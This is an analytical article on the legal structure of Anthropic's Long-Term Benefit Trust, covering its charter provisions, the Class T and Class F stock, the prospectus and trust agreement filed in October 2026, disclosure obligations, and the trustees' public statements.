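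The Oversight Board also publishes its charter and bylaws, its decisions on individual posts, its advisory opinions on Meta's policies, and regular transparency reports. The trust agreement commits the Board to explaining its reasoning clearly to the public while respecting users' privacy. The Board can do this without releasing transcripts of its deliberations.

Meta's example shows that a company can publish a Delaware purpose trust's agreement, with amendments and signatures. It is weaker evidence that publication would have had few drawbacks for Anthropic. The Oversight Board's trust owns the company that runs the Board, and its job is to keep a review service independent and funded. It does not choose Meta's directors, so investors can learn almost nothing from its agreement about who controls Meta. Anthropic's agreement covers who controls Anthropic, including how stockholders can take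 control back.

The Oversight Board also needs more publicity than the Trust does. It decides disputes for users, who have to know that it exists, how to appeal and why they won or lost. Anthropic's trustees can elect a director without explaining the choice to anyone outside the company. The comparison therefore supports publishing the Trust's rules much more than it supports expecting the trustees to publish reasons for each decision.

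## What the corporate charter shows

Two weeks after asking whether the Trust was powerless, Stein-Perlman obtained Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, which contains part of the Trust's legal basis. He got the certificate and its earlier versions from the State of Delaware on 11 June 2024 and posted about them on LessWrong the next day. In *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, Stein-Perlman (2024) advised people not to read the certificate itself. He thought it contained only one new fact of moderate importance, the share of votes needed to change the Trust.

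He also put the charters in an online folder. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, came across the folder in February 2026 while looking for changes in the company's stated mission.

The charter is better evidence than the company's announcement or the lawyers' post because its wording binds the company. But most of the people who read it for the public were not corporate lawyers. Stein-Perlman wrote that he would probably have missed a well-hidden loophole, and asked for someone with legal expertise to check.

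### When the Trust could fill its seats

Of the two seats on the five-member board that would never go to the Trust, the 2024 charter gave one to the holders of voting common stock and the other to a group called the Electing Preferred Holders. (Preferred stock is the kind that investors in start-ups usually buy, and it normally puts them ahead of common stockholders if the company is sold or closed.)

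The Trust's right to its third seat began on the "Final Phase-In Date", a definition quoted in the comments on *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. This was the earlier of 24 May 2027 and eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion in total. The fundraising condition was met first, and the right took effect in November 2024. The board must therefore have made its determination around March 2024, when Amazon invested another $2.75 billion.

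That date shows only when the Trust could elect a third director. One commenter inferred from the company's fundraising that the Trust "probably has" three of the five directors. The Trust had the right to elect three by then, but its appointees didn't become a majority until 2026.

### Five days' notice

The charter also supplies details missing from the 2023 accounts of the trustees' right to advance notice. From July 2024, Anthropic had to give the Trust five calendar days to intervene before selling or transferring stock with half or more of the total voting power. In the 2026 charter, loops found that the company must also notify the Trust before transferring a sufficiently capable AI model. This closes off one way to bypass the trustees, because control of Anthropic's board would matter much less if the company had already moved its best model elsewhere.

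Five days gives the trustees little time to understand the deal, agree that it is bad and find new directors willing to serve. They could in principle change most of the board in that time, because they need nobody else's vote to replace the directors they elect. Stein-Perlman wished the trigger were 2% of the votes instead of 50%, though he admitted that he didn't know how much trouble this would cause the company. At 50%, a buyer could gain a lot of influence before this clause required anyone to tell the trustees.

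### Converting the Class T stock

Stein-Perlman was most interested in the vote called the "Transfer Approval Threshold". Stockholders could reach the threshold in two ways, and both became harder in November 2025, a year after the Final Phase-In Date.

| Stock whose holders must agree | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **First way (all three needed)** | | |
| Voting common stock held by the founders | More than 50% | At least 75% |
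| Series A preferred stock, from an early funding round | More than 50% | At least 50% |
| Other voting preferred stock | More than 50% | At least 75% |
| **Second way** | | |
| All voting stock together, without the Class T votes | At least 75% | At least 85% |

Under these numbers, the founders had a good deal of power to protect the Trust from investors. From November 2025, anyone with just over a quarter of the founders' voting shares could block the first way, and anyone with just over 15% of all the votes could block the second. If the founders who wanted to keep the Trust held both of these stakes, outside investors could not reach the threshold even by voting unanimously. The Trust had much less protection against founders and investors acting together.

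Amending the Class T provisions also required the approval of at least 75% of the board, or four directors on a full board of five. Once the Trust had elected three of the five, the other two would need the support of two Trust-elected directors to pass an amendment. Stein-Perlman thought this gave the Trust "tons of protection" from changes to the charter, but not necessarily from whatever the trust agreement allowed.

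He was less sure how the provisions fitted together. He wrote that if Anthropic's 2023 announcement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, was referring to this threshold when it described the supermajority provision, the description was "odd and misleading". Another part of the charter seemed to prevent anyone from overriding the trustees. As he read it, the Class T stock would exist until the Trust decided to convert it, and Anthropic could not take away the holder's powers while the stock existed. He thought this reading "seems crazy", suspected that he had misunderstood the clause, and put the problem in a footnote.

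Two years later, loops read the September 2026 charter in much the same way, as requiring both the Trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes of stock to convert Class T stock into normal common stock. If so, the stockholders' vote is an extra condition, and the percentages that readers had been studying since 2024 did not let stockholders overrule the trustees. loops found no provision in the charter that would let other stockholders override the Trust.

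Anthropic had nevertheless told the public that stockholders could do so. loops concluded that the mechanism had to be in the Trust's own documents, presumably the trust agreement. This deduction was reasonable, but it depended on a difficult reading of the charter and on the company's 2023 description still being accurate. It also meant that nobody outside knew the percentages, because the trust agreement did not have to use the charter's figures. One possibility was that the agreement obliged the trustees to consent to a conversion after a large enough stockholder vote, which would make their apparent veto in the charter a formality.

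### Changes from 2021 to 2026

Willison found that the company's stated public purpose had changed once. In 2021 it was to develop AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". All the later versions in the folder, which went up to 2024, refer instead to humanity's long-term benefit. The newer wording gives a trustee better grounds for objecting to a product that is useful now but dangerous later, because the older phrase covers almost any useful technology.

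A more worrying change for the Trust was that, by March 2025, the charter allowed certain board decisions to require the approval of either the preferred stockholders' director or 61% of all directors. These decisions were listed in the investors' rights agreement, which was not public. Three Trust-elected directors voting together on a board of five would have had 60% of the votes, just short of the threshold. If the list included dismissing the chief executive, they would have needed the support of one of the other two directors to do so.

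loops reported that this rule was no longer in the charter by September 2026. The preferred stockholders' director, Yasmin Razavi, kept a narrower power there. If she does not approve certain issues of new stock, for example for an employee option plan, provisions protecting some existing holders against dilution take effect. loops thought that the investors' rights agreement probably gave her other powers.

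By then the Trust had elected four of the seven directors. The other three were Razavi and the two Amodeis. Anthropic had not announced that the trustees chose Chris Liddell, one of the four, but loops worked it out by elimination.

The chief executive breaks ties on this board if he is a director and has no conflict of interest in the matter. With all four of its seats filled, the Trust's directors could outvote the other three, who were two of the company's co-founders and an investor. Jay Kreps's departure left one of the Trust's seats empty, so a vote along those lines would be tied at three each, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, would decide it. The Trust's directors would therefore normally lose such a vote until the Trust used its right to a majority and filled the seat. loops wrote in a footnote that the trustees "should really get on filling that vacant seat".

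Otherwise the September amendment changed little about the Trust. loops expected Anthropic to amend the charter again just before the offering closed, and thought that version, which would give the founders special voting rights, would be much more interesting. The prospectus confirmed that Anthropic would issue the founders' Class F share at that point.

### What reassured the critics

Stein-Perlman found nothing bad in the charter and called this "a small positive update". He wrote in the post that all his earlier concerns remained in some form, but in a later comment he was less worried about two of them.

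The lawyers had stated that the company and some stockholders could enforce the Trust. Stein-Perlman had feared that this made the Trust easy to subvert. Someone independent of Anthropic then told him that it was a normal feature of Delaware law and mattered only if the Trust broke its own rules. He was pleased, but he hadn't checked this and remained somewhat suspicious. It is still unclear from this explanation how easily an investor could accuse the trustees of breaking the rules, because that depends on the duties in the trust agreement.

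The other was the Transfer Approval Threshold. Stein-Perlman had called it "pretty low" until November 2025. After trying to work out who owned Anthropic's stock, he tentatively decided that it was "super reasonable". His revised view is weak evidence, because he also concluded that outsiders could not really do the calculation. A charter sets out classes of stock but does not name the holders. Some Series C shares had votes and others did not, and he could not tell which investors had which.

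Contracts can also transfer votes between people without any change to the charter. Among the exhibits filed in October 2026, Rijo found two irrevocable proxies that let Dario Amodei vote the shares of charitable stockholders. Even a complete list of Anthropic's stockholders would therefore not have shown who could reach the threshold.

The charter could not resolve Stein-Perlman's remaining worries about how the trustees had used their powers. Those worries now included the trustees' failure to replace two colleagues who had left. He asked again for the trust agreement, but by then he called this a low priority.

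In the comments on *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, readers also wanted to see other "useful documents": the trust documents, the company's bylaws, and the Amended and Restated Voting Agreement. The questions alongside the list indicate why these documents might matter.

One commenter did not understand how stockholders could call a vote to undo the Class T stock after the Trust had chosen most of the board, and guessed that the procedure was in the bylaws. The procedure matters because a right to outvote the trustees is weaker if directors they chose can keep the question off the agenda.

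Morley and colleagues had written that trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic combines the pursuit of profit with its mission. The same commenter asked whether this gave the trustees a positive duty to make sure the company turned a profit. If so, stockholders might have a legal objection to a trustee who wanted to hold back a lucrative but risky model. The commenter also asked why Anthropic had chosen a purpose trust instead of a charitable one, and whether the Trust would have failed to qualify as a charity.

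### The voting agreement

The voting agreement is the hardest document on that list to account for, and it could affect the trustees' most important power. The question, raised in one of the 2024 comments, is whether the agreement covers the Class T stock and, if so, whether it lets anyone direct how the Trust votes.

The clues that loops found in the September 2026 charter suggest that the agreement was in force and involved the Trust. The charter exempts the Trust's signing of the agreement from the limits on transferring Class T stock, and lawyers would have little reason to add that exemption unless the Trust had signed or was expected to.

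The exemption is also modest evidence that the agreement relates to the Trust's votes. Promising someone else a say over how a share is voted can amount to giving away part of the share, which is presumably why the drafters included the exemption. Voting agreements at venture-backed start-ups commonly require signatories to vote for directors nominated by particular investors or founders. If this agreement had such a clause covering the Trust's seats, the trustees would have the formal power to elect directors but little choice of whom to elect.

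The Trust may have signed for a more innocent reason. These agreements also commonly fix the size of the board and commit the parties to respecting each other's seats, so the Trust might have signed to protect itself by holding the other stockholders to those promises. The clues in the charter fit either explanation.

Companies often end such agreements when they go public, so Anthropic may have let this one lapse or replaced it with the stockholders' agreement that Rijo lists among the exhibits. The earlier agreement's terms would still matter for judging the directors whom the Trust elected before the offering. If the trustees had to accept someone else's nominees, those appointments are weak evidence of the trustees' own judgement.

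## The trust agreement and prospectus filed in October 2026

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published the previously unpublished trust agreement on the SEC's website. Rijo lists it as Exhibit 99.1 to the prospectus, followed by a founder agreement, Exhibit 99.2. The SEC's numbering puts charters and bylaws under 3, documents defining investors' rights under 4, material contracts under 10 and any additional documents under 99. So Anthropic did not file the trust agreement among its fourteen material contracts, which affects how reliably the public will hear of later amendments.

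The redactions Rijo describes are in commercial agreements, and a company can redact only information that isn't material to investors. It would be hard to argue that investors don't care who can overrule the body that elects most of the board, so the trust agreement's main terms are probably unredacted. This doesn't confirm that the exhibit has no redactions.

It is also unclear whether Exhibit 99.1 is the original agreement or a version revised for the offering. The board and the Class T stock have both changed since the company's lawyers summarised the original in 2023, so some revision is likely, and any given clause may no longer match their summary.

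The prospectus went through several versions. According to Financer's *Anthropic IPO*, a guide for retail investors, the final one is dated 18 November, the day before trading began. The prospectus is better evidence than the company's earlier announcements because people who bought the shares can sue Anthropic over a materially misleading statement in the registration statement, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. They can also sue its directors. But the SEC does not vouch for the contents, as Anthropic had to state on the cover.

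### Who elects the board

Anthropic qualifies the Trust's main power twice on the cover. It writes that the Trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors, and that these directors will be a majority of the board's "authorized" members. "Generally" implies exceptions, which the cover does not list. "Authorized" means that the majority includes empty seats, so the description will still be true if the Trust leaves some of its seats unfilled, as it did after Jay Kreps resigned.

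The founders' Class F share controls the elections for the other seats. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that issuing more stock cannot dilute it. Its votes grow with the number of Class A shares, the ones sold to the public:

Class F votes = Class A votes × (50.1 ÷ 49.9), or about 1.004 votes for every Class A vote

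If Anthropic sold another billion Class A shares, the Class F share would gain slightly more than a billion votes. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that Class A holders generally cannot affect the outcome of a stockholder vote "regardless of how they vote".

The founders' financial stake is much smaller. Lichtenberg reports that each of the seven owns about 240 million Class A shares, or roughly 1.7 billion together. He also reports that Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for public benefit, which implies a total of around 17 billion shares. The founders therefore own about a tenth of the company, and would own about 2% after giving away the 80% they have pledged. They would still control the general vote, because each founder can give away up to 98% of their shares and keep a say over the Class F share.

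The founders have to agree to use this power. The newsletter Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, reports that if a majority of the continuing founders cannot agree, the Class F votes generally follow the proportions of the Class A vote. If Class A holders then split 60–40, so does the whole vote, and ordinary stockholders decide the matter. Seven founders can deadlock on a yes-or-no question only if someone abstains, but if departures leave an even number, they can also deadlock by splitting equally.

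The Class F share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. If only three were left and each had an equal say, two of them could direct 50.1% of the general vote.

The Class T share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic for as long as they have the Class F share, and that the Trust will run it once enough of them leave. His second prediction depends on the trustees wanting to run the company. If they kept choosing directors who deferred to management, the next chief executive would gain more from the founders' departure than the trustees would.

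Founder control through special stock is common. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Having a separate body elect most of the board is much rarer. Lichtenberg compares Anthropic's arrangement with that of the New York Times Company, where a trust of the Ochs-Sulzberger family holds most of a class of stock that elects about 70% of the directors. The family has a financial stake in the company, which Anthropic's trustees are not supposed to have.

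### How the two special shares limit each other

The Trust and the founders can together elect every director, but they vote in different elections, so Popular AI warns against adding their powers as if both were percentages of the same vote. The more important interaction between their powers is in decisions that need both the board and the stockholders.

Under Delaware law, the board must normally approve a merger, a sale of substantially all the company's assets or a change to the charter before stockholders vote on it. A majority of the voting stock must then agree. At Anthropic, the Trust's directors can therefore block any of these decisions, even if the founders support it, as long as all of the Trust's seats are full and its directors vote together. The founders can also block any that the Trust's directors support. The directors have legal duties to the company, however, and need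 not do what the trustees want.

A hostile bidder who bought every Class A share would have only 49.9% of the general vote and no say over the Trust's seats. The bidder would face these two obstacles before a court had to consider a public benefit corporation's freedom to refuse a generous offer.

The company also planned for a time without the founders. According to KSL, once the Class F share is gone, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term. Boards like this were once a popular defence against takeovers, because a hostile buyer has to win elections in more than one year to gain control. Most large US companies now elect all directors annually, which makes the directors more responsive to stockholders.

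As long as the Trust elects a majority of the directors, a buyer could not gain control of the board by winning the remaining seats. The three-year terms would therefore matter most if the Class T stock also disappeared or came under someone else's control. Anthropic considered both possibilities. KSL reports that the filing describes such arrangements as a way to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". If someone with no commitment to the mission obtained the Class T stock, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. That offers some protection, but the new holder could elect directors who gave that purpose very little weight.

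KSL explains that the Trust's power makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which means it need not have an independent committee for nominating directors. Anthropic used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee, so a structure it presents as independent oversight also gave an executive a formal role in finding directors. The trustees can still choose people the committee did not suggest, unless the trust agreement or another contract restricts them.

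The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, both elected by the Trust. The trustees' choices probably affect safety decisions most directly through this committee.

### Employees and business partners

Class E stock lets employees vote on a few matters, which Popular AI describes as specified protections. According to Rijo, employees lose the stock if they join a competitor. The rule stops rival companies from gaining votes by hiring Anthropic's staff.

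However, many employees presumably own ordinary shares or have options, so their wealth depends on the company's value even though the Class E stock pays nothing. They also know more about the company than most outside investors, and some will have joined because of its mission. Employees could side with the trustees against the founders because of that mission, or side with the founders to protect the share price.

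The largest business partners have much less say. Holders of Class N stock, who according to Lichtenberg include Amazon and Google, have no vote except where the law requires one. Shares sold to an unaffiliated buyer become Class A shares with one vote each, but all Class A shares together have only 49.9% of the vote. Rijo also reports that Amazon agreed to cap its stake at 12%.

These partners supplied a lot of the money around the offering. In *Anthropic After the IPO*, Zinner (2026) reports that Google bought about $10 billion of stock and Broadcom, which supplies computing equipment, about $1 billion. Whichever class of stock they received, they could not outvote the founders, but they may still have influence as suppliers and lenders. A company that depends on Google for chips and finance has reasons besides voting rights to listen to Google, and the trust agreement cannot remove those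 reasons.

### The terms of the agreement

**Purpose and duties.** Anthropic writes in the prospectus that it created the Trust to help ensure that the company "responsibly balances its goals as a public benefit corporation". In 2023, it emphasised aligning its governance with its mission. The wording differs partly because a prospectus is written for investors. But balance is a demanding standard for a trustee who wants to put safety first, because it means considering stockholders' returns and the people affected by the company as well as the long-term benefit of humanity.

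This helps answer whether the trustees have a duty to make sure Anthropic turns a profit, a question from the 2024 discussion of the charter. A duty to support balance would not by itself prevent trustees from backing an expensive delay to a dangerous model, but their decision would be harder to defend if they ignored the cost entirely. How much harder depends on the precise duty in Exhibit 99.1 and how much discretion it leaves them.

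The cover describes the trustees as "financially disinterested" and the Trust as "intended to operate as an independent body". The available descriptions of the trustees' terms, their pay and the method of choosing their successors still date from 2023.

The listing makes it harder to keep trustees free of a financial stake in the company. While Anthropic was private, a trustee could not easily have bought its shares. Now anyone with a brokerage account can, and trustees whose pensions are in broad index funds may come to own a little without choosing to. A ban on any holding would exclude many plausible candidates, while exempting diversified funds would be more practical and would reduce trustees' independence only slightly.

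Popular AI reports, citing the prospectus, that the trustees exert influence mainly by choosing directors and giving advice. They need good information to advise well, but the description of their right to request it still comes from the 2023 post by Morley and colleagues.

Now that Anthropic is listed, federal law also bars it from selectively giving important unpublished information to stockholders who are likely to trade on it, but allows it to share such information with people who have agreed to keep it confidential. Anthropic can therefore still brief the trustees about an unreleased model. The trustees cannot trade on what they learn, and confidentiality will probably make them more guarded in public than before the listing.

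Exhibit 99.1 sets how large a stake stockholders need to enforce the trust agreement and how long they must have held it. These terms matter more now that the company has public stockholders. A low threshold might let a hedge fund sue trustees who sacrificed profit, while a high one might leave enforcement to the founders and the company, whom the trustees are supposed to oversee.

Delaware's law on public benefit corporations separately lets public stockholders sue directors who neglect their duty to balance profit with other interests. The plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's stock or, if it is listed, shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. At the offer price of $83, $2 million is about 24,100 shares. A small group of committed investors could afford that, whereas 2% of Anthropic would have cost them tens of billions of dollars. But the suit concerns the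 directors' conduct and does not let stockholders enforce the trust agreement.

**Amendment and termination.** The supermajority provision is now publicly disclosed, and the group that can use it is identifiable. Mowshowitz, after a close reading of the prospectus, reports that the founders can overrule the Trust "with the employees". His wording implies that the founders cannot do so alone, although they hold a majority of the general vote, and overruling the trustees may be one of the limited matters on which Class E stock votes. It also implies that insiders hold the power to override, whereas the 2024 argument placed that power with outside investors. The exact percentages affect how united the staff would have to be. It also matters who takes the founders' place in this vote after the Class F share lapses, because Anthropic expects the company to outlive their involvement.

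### Whether the Trust is powerless

Stein-Perlman suspected in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that stockholders could take away the trustees' powers as soon as the trustees displeased them. The prospectus does not support this for outside investors. Public investors cannot outvote the founders in a general vote, and the largest business partners mostly hold non-voting stock. If the trustees and founders agreed to delay a profitable model, outside investors could sell their shares, sue or complain, but they could not replace the board.

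The suspicion is much more plausible if it is about insiders. Suppose the Trust's directors tried to dismiss Dario Amodei over a safety dispute. According to Mowshowitz, the other founders and most of the staff could overrule the Trust if they sided with him. OpenAI's directors gave way to similar pressure in 2023, although the staff there had no formal vote. Trustees who foresaw being overruled might never start the dispute, which was Stein-Perlman's point about threats.

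The trustees would have a better chance if the company were divided. The founders need allies among the employees, and employees who shared the trustees' worry could withhold their votes. Changing the Trust also takes more organisation than winning an argument inside the company. Even if the founders succeeded, they would have to explain to customers, regulators and investors why they had overruled the body they created to oversee them. "Powerless" is therefore too strong. The Trust has substantial protection from investors but limited protection from a united company, and most serious disagreements about safety are likely to arise inside the company.

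Trustees have no direct power over the business, so they cannot vote down a product launch or a contract for chips. The *Wall Street Journal* article that Bilanz published in German says trustees can block important company decisions, which is wrong as a description of direct power. Popular AI reports that Anthropic explicitly denies in the prospectus that the trustees have authority over day-to-day management or strategy. The Class T share also has no vote on the matters that go to stockholders generally.

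The claim is accurate in some narrower cases. Delaware law ordinarily gives each class of stock a separate vote on charter amendments that would damage its rights, so the Trust should be able to block an amendment that weakens the Class T share. This protection would not help much if insiders instead used the supermajority provision to change the Trust. The Responsible Scaling Policy also requires the trustees' approval for certain Risk Reports and for the choice of outside reviewers, but the board can revise that policy.

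For most other decisions, the trustees would have to act through the board, either by persuading the Trust's directors to oppose a plan or by electing new ones who would. This gives them considerable power, but it is slower than a veto and depends on directors who must use their own judgement. A director who blocked a decision only because a trustee asked could be in breach of their duties to the company.

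### The questions from 2024

The filing resolved some of the questions from 2024 and made it possible to answer others. The table cites Exhibit 99.1 where an answer depends on the wording of the trust agreement.

| Question | Position after the filing |
| --- | --- |
| Who are the trustees? | Answered: four people, with a fifth seat empty in October 2026 |
| Will the Trust get its majority? | Yes, it can elect a majority of the authorized seats |
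| Could Amazon and Google end the Trust together? | Very unlikely, since their Class N stock generally has no vote |
| Who can overrule the trustees? | The founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading |
| What share of the votes does that take? | Not on the prospectus's cover; a matter for Exhibit 99.1 |
| Which stockholders can enforce the trust agreement? | Described only in general terms in 2023; a matter for Exhibit 99.1 |
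| Must trustees make sure that the company is profitable? | Partly answered: Anthropic describes the aim as balance |
| Did the old voting agreement restrict the Trust's choice of directors? | Still unknown; no exhibit has that name in Rijo's inventory |
| Will the public learn of changes to the Trust? | Sometimes, depending on what changes |

The question about the old voting agreement may never be answered. If Anthropic ended that contract at the offering, it has no clear reason under securities law to publish the terms afterwards.

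### What later filings will show

A listed company has to file a Form 8-K with the SEC after certain events, usually within four business days. Several of these events involve the Trust.

When the Trust elects a director between stockholders' meetings, Anthropic must report the appointment and its date. It must also describe any arrangement with other people under which the director was chosen, such as a contract obliging the trustees to accept someone's nominee. Anthropic must also report when the Trust removes a director, but it generally does not have to explain the removal unless it was for cause.

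Resignations could be more revealing. If a director leaves over a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices, Anthropic must describe the circumstances and file any letter the director writes about them. A Trust-elected director who resigned over a model's release could put the reasons on public record. But the director could instead cite other commitments and not mention the dispute, as people leaving boards often do.

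Anthropic must also report changes to its charter or bylaws, unless it has already disclosed them in the documents it sends to stockholders before a vote. Anyone watching the Trust will no longer have to order new copies of the charter from Delaware every few months to see whether it has changed. Anthropic must publish the results of votes at stockholder meetings, including the number of votes on each side.

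Amendments to the trust agreement are less certain to appear quickly. The company has to report a material change to a material agreement outside its ordinary business, and a lower threshold for overruling the trustees would surely qualify. For a smaller change, such as a new limit on the trustees' requests for information, its lawyers would have to decide whether the change was material. Filing the agreement under number 99 may give them some room to argue that it was not. Promising to publish every amendment would remove the doubt and is close to what Stein-Perlman asked for in 2024.

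The main reporting rules cover the appointment of a new Anthropic director but not changes among the trustees, because trustees are neither directors nor officers of the company. The trustees nonetheless choose most of the directors. Anthropic has announced trustee appointments in the past and has good reasons to continue doing so.

Anthropic will also file an annual report and send out a proxy statement before each annual meeting. The first annual report will be due by the end of March 2027 if the company's financial year ends in December. These documents will describe the directors, their independence and the board's committees, and readers can compare the description of the Trust from year to year. A new qualification next to the word "generally" would be worth noticing.

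No filing rule requires Anthropic to disclose the trustees' minutes or their advice to management, including candidates they rejected, warnings they gave in private and approvals they refused under the Responsible Scaling Policy. Such a refusal might matter to investors, but US law imposes no general duty to disclose everything that matters to them. In 2024, the Supreme Court held that silence alone does not support a claim under the SEC's main anti-fraud rule, though a half-truth can. For instance, it could be misleading for Anthropic to tell investors that the trustees had reviewed a model without saying that they had objected to it.

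### The right to inspect company records

Delaware law also lets stockholders demand to inspect a corporation's books and records for a "proper purpose", meaning one reasonably related to their interest as stockholders. Curiosity about how the trustees behave isn't a proper purpose, but investigating suspected mismanagement is, if the stockholder can show some credible basis for the suspicion.

Delaware narrowed this right in 2025. The law now lists the records that a stockholder can normally see, including minutes of board and committee meetings, materials that directors received in connection with their decisions, and recent written consents by which stockholders acted without a meeting. The stockholder must describe the purpose and the records in reasonable detail, and the records must relate specifically to that purpose. The company can require the stockholder to keep the records confidential,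 so a successful demand may not make them public.

The list is useful for studying the Trust because it can cover documents the trustees create. As the only holder of Class T stock, the Trust can easily elect a director by written consent, and that consent would be a record of stockholder action. If the trustees send the board a warning before a vote, the warning may be among the materials for that decision. A stockholder investigating whether directors had ignored a serious risk might therefore obtain it.

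But the inspection right does not normally cover the trustees' own minutes, because they are records of the Trust, which is a separate legal body and not a subsidiary of Anthropic. A private phone call between a trustee and Dario Amodei might leave no company record.

The Trust is a stockholder, so it should have a stockholder's right to inspect the company's records, unless it has agreed to limits. Its contractual right to information is probably more convenient, but if Anthropic refused a request under the contract, the trustees might be able to go to court as stockholders. Directors have a broader right to see records for purposes related to their position, so the directors whom the trustees elect have better access than the trustees do.

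### Reactions to the filing

Mowshowitz describes the Trust as "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The current trustees fit this description, as they are a health executive, a national-security specialist, an economist and an astrophysicist. By contrast, the first group in 2023 included Paul Christiano, who had spent his career on AI alignment. Anthropic's prospectus nevertheless lists AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise.

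Governance skills may be most of what the job requires, since the trustees mainly choose directors rather than evaluate models. Former central bankers know how independent bodies resist pressure, and Stubbs has advised the government on national security. The trustees would be weaker in a technical dispute. If management told them that a new model's risks were acceptable, they would need either enough expertise to disagree or an outside reviewer they trusted.

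Mowshowitz was also disappointed by the rest of the prospectus. He writes that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem and plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In his reading, Anthropic would not slow frontier development unless the whole industry did, and its business plan depends on AI that improves AI. If he is right, trustees who asked for a costly pause would be asking the company to depart from what it had just told investors. The prospectus would not legally prevent a pause, but it would make one harder to request.

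Popular AI raises a different objection. It accepts that the structure could protect long-term research from demands for quick returns, but says the structure concentrates authority in a small group whose judgements about safety, access and acceptable use may shape Claude for years. Buying shares or paying for a subscription gives others little influence over those judgements. The objection would remain even if the trustees were excellent and fully independent, because the public does not choose them.

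In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, for the legal site Lawfare, Frazier (2026) discussed the prospectus with Roberto Tallarita, an assistant professor at Harvard Law School who studies stakeholder governance and unequal voting rights. They considered what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit. Insulation from investors is only part of an answer at Anthropic, because the founders and employees also own shares and would lose money if a delay cut the company's value. The founders' pledge to give away 80% of their equity reduces their incentive to avoid such a delay, but it does not bind the employees, whose votes the founders would need to overrule the Trust.

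## What trustees and people close to them have said

The filings set out the trustees' powers, but only the trustees and the people who deal with them can describe what they do in practice, and few have done so publicly. The Trust does not appear to have its own website or annual letter. None of the three public sources on the Trust that Stein-Perlman listed in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* was by a trustee.

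Since then, trustees have made most of their statements through the company. Anthropic worded its 2025 notice about Richard Fontaine as an announcement by the Trust, but it appeared on the company's website and quoted Dario Amodei as well as Fontaine and the Trust's chair, Neil Buddy Shah.

### The commentary in the Public Benefit Report

The Trust's main public statement as a body is the closing commentary in Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). The commentary starts on page 17 and is at most two pages long. It follows a foreword by Daniela Amodei and the company's assessment of its own progress.

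Anthropic divides that assessment into five goals, which it calls pillars: solving the technical problems of AI safety, getting safe practices adopted everywhere and backed by law, strengthening democracy and global stability, expanding prosperity, and ensuring that everyone shares AI's benefits. None of these is about how Anthropic governs itself, so a company could report honestly on all five without discussing whether its trustees get good information or whether its board listens to them. The commentary is the only part of the report with the Trust's name in its title, so it is the natural place for the trustees to discuss their own work.

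A statement in a company's own publication can still be useful evidence. Investors rely on auditors' opinions, which appear in companies' annual reports. But auditors follow public standards on what to examine and how to word their conclusions, and can lose their licences for signing a false opinion. The trustees have no equivalent standards, so the value of their commentary depends on how specific it is. An account of a decision they opposed, with a date and the outcome, would be strong evidence that they had scrutinised the company. Praise would be much weaker, because Anthropic would gladly publish it whether or not the trustees had looked closely.

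The trustees also have their own reason to be kind to Anthropic. They elect most of the board, so if they wrote that the company was failing at its mission, readers would ask why they had not replaced any directors. But they have more leverage than most guest contributors, because Anthropic would find it awkward to refuse to print criticism from the people who choose its directors.

Because the report is annual, later commentaries should be more useful than the first. If the trustees raise a concern one year, readers can check the next year whether they raise it again and whether the company has done anything about it.

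### What trustees said on joining

Quotations in an appointment notice are weak evidence because the new trustee has barely started the job and would presumably have turned it down if they had concluded that the Trust was a sham. Some details are still informative.

Fontaine said that his conversations with "Dario, Daniela, and the LTBT team" had convinced him that Anthropic took the implications of AI seriously. This is a rare first-hand detail about how the Trust recruits. The trustees have to consult the company about new appointments, and Fontaine's remark shows that he had talked to both Amodeis by the time he joined.

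Such meetings make sense, since a candidate should want to question the people they will oversee. The meetings also let the founders form an opinion of the candidate and pass it on. The founders have no veto, but the trustees might hesitate to appoint someone the founders disliked, and an outsider would never hear about it.

It's unclear whether Fontaine meant the other trustees or their support staff when he referred to the "LTBT team". The difference matters because trustees with their own staff could check what management told them more easily than trustees who relied on Anthropic's employees for research.

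Shah has commented on each of the three most recent appointments, mostly to praise the new trustee's experience. When Ben Bernanke joined in July 2026, Shah also named a standard for choosing trustees: "expertise, independence, and sound judgment". He didn't explain how the trustees test a candidate's independence. In the same notice, Anthropic wrote that trustees do not share in its profits and are paid only for their time and service, but it did not say how much.

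In the notice, Bernanke spoke in general terms, saying that AI's effects would depend partly on the institutions people build around it and that he would contribute in any way he could. *前美联储主席伯南克加入Anthropic监督机构 将关注AI就业与金融风险* (2026), a brief by the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai, reports, citing the *Financial Times*, that he was particularly concerned about white-collar jobs, the labour market and the financial risks of the boom in AI investment.

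The last of these is missing from Anthropic's notice, although the company did mention AI's effects on workers and the economy. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time and had benefited from the boom as much as almost any company. A company's press office would be unlikely to suggest that a trustee raise the possibility that the boom is dangerous. The evidence is a single second-hand sentence, but it is a better sign of independent thinking than anything in the official notices.

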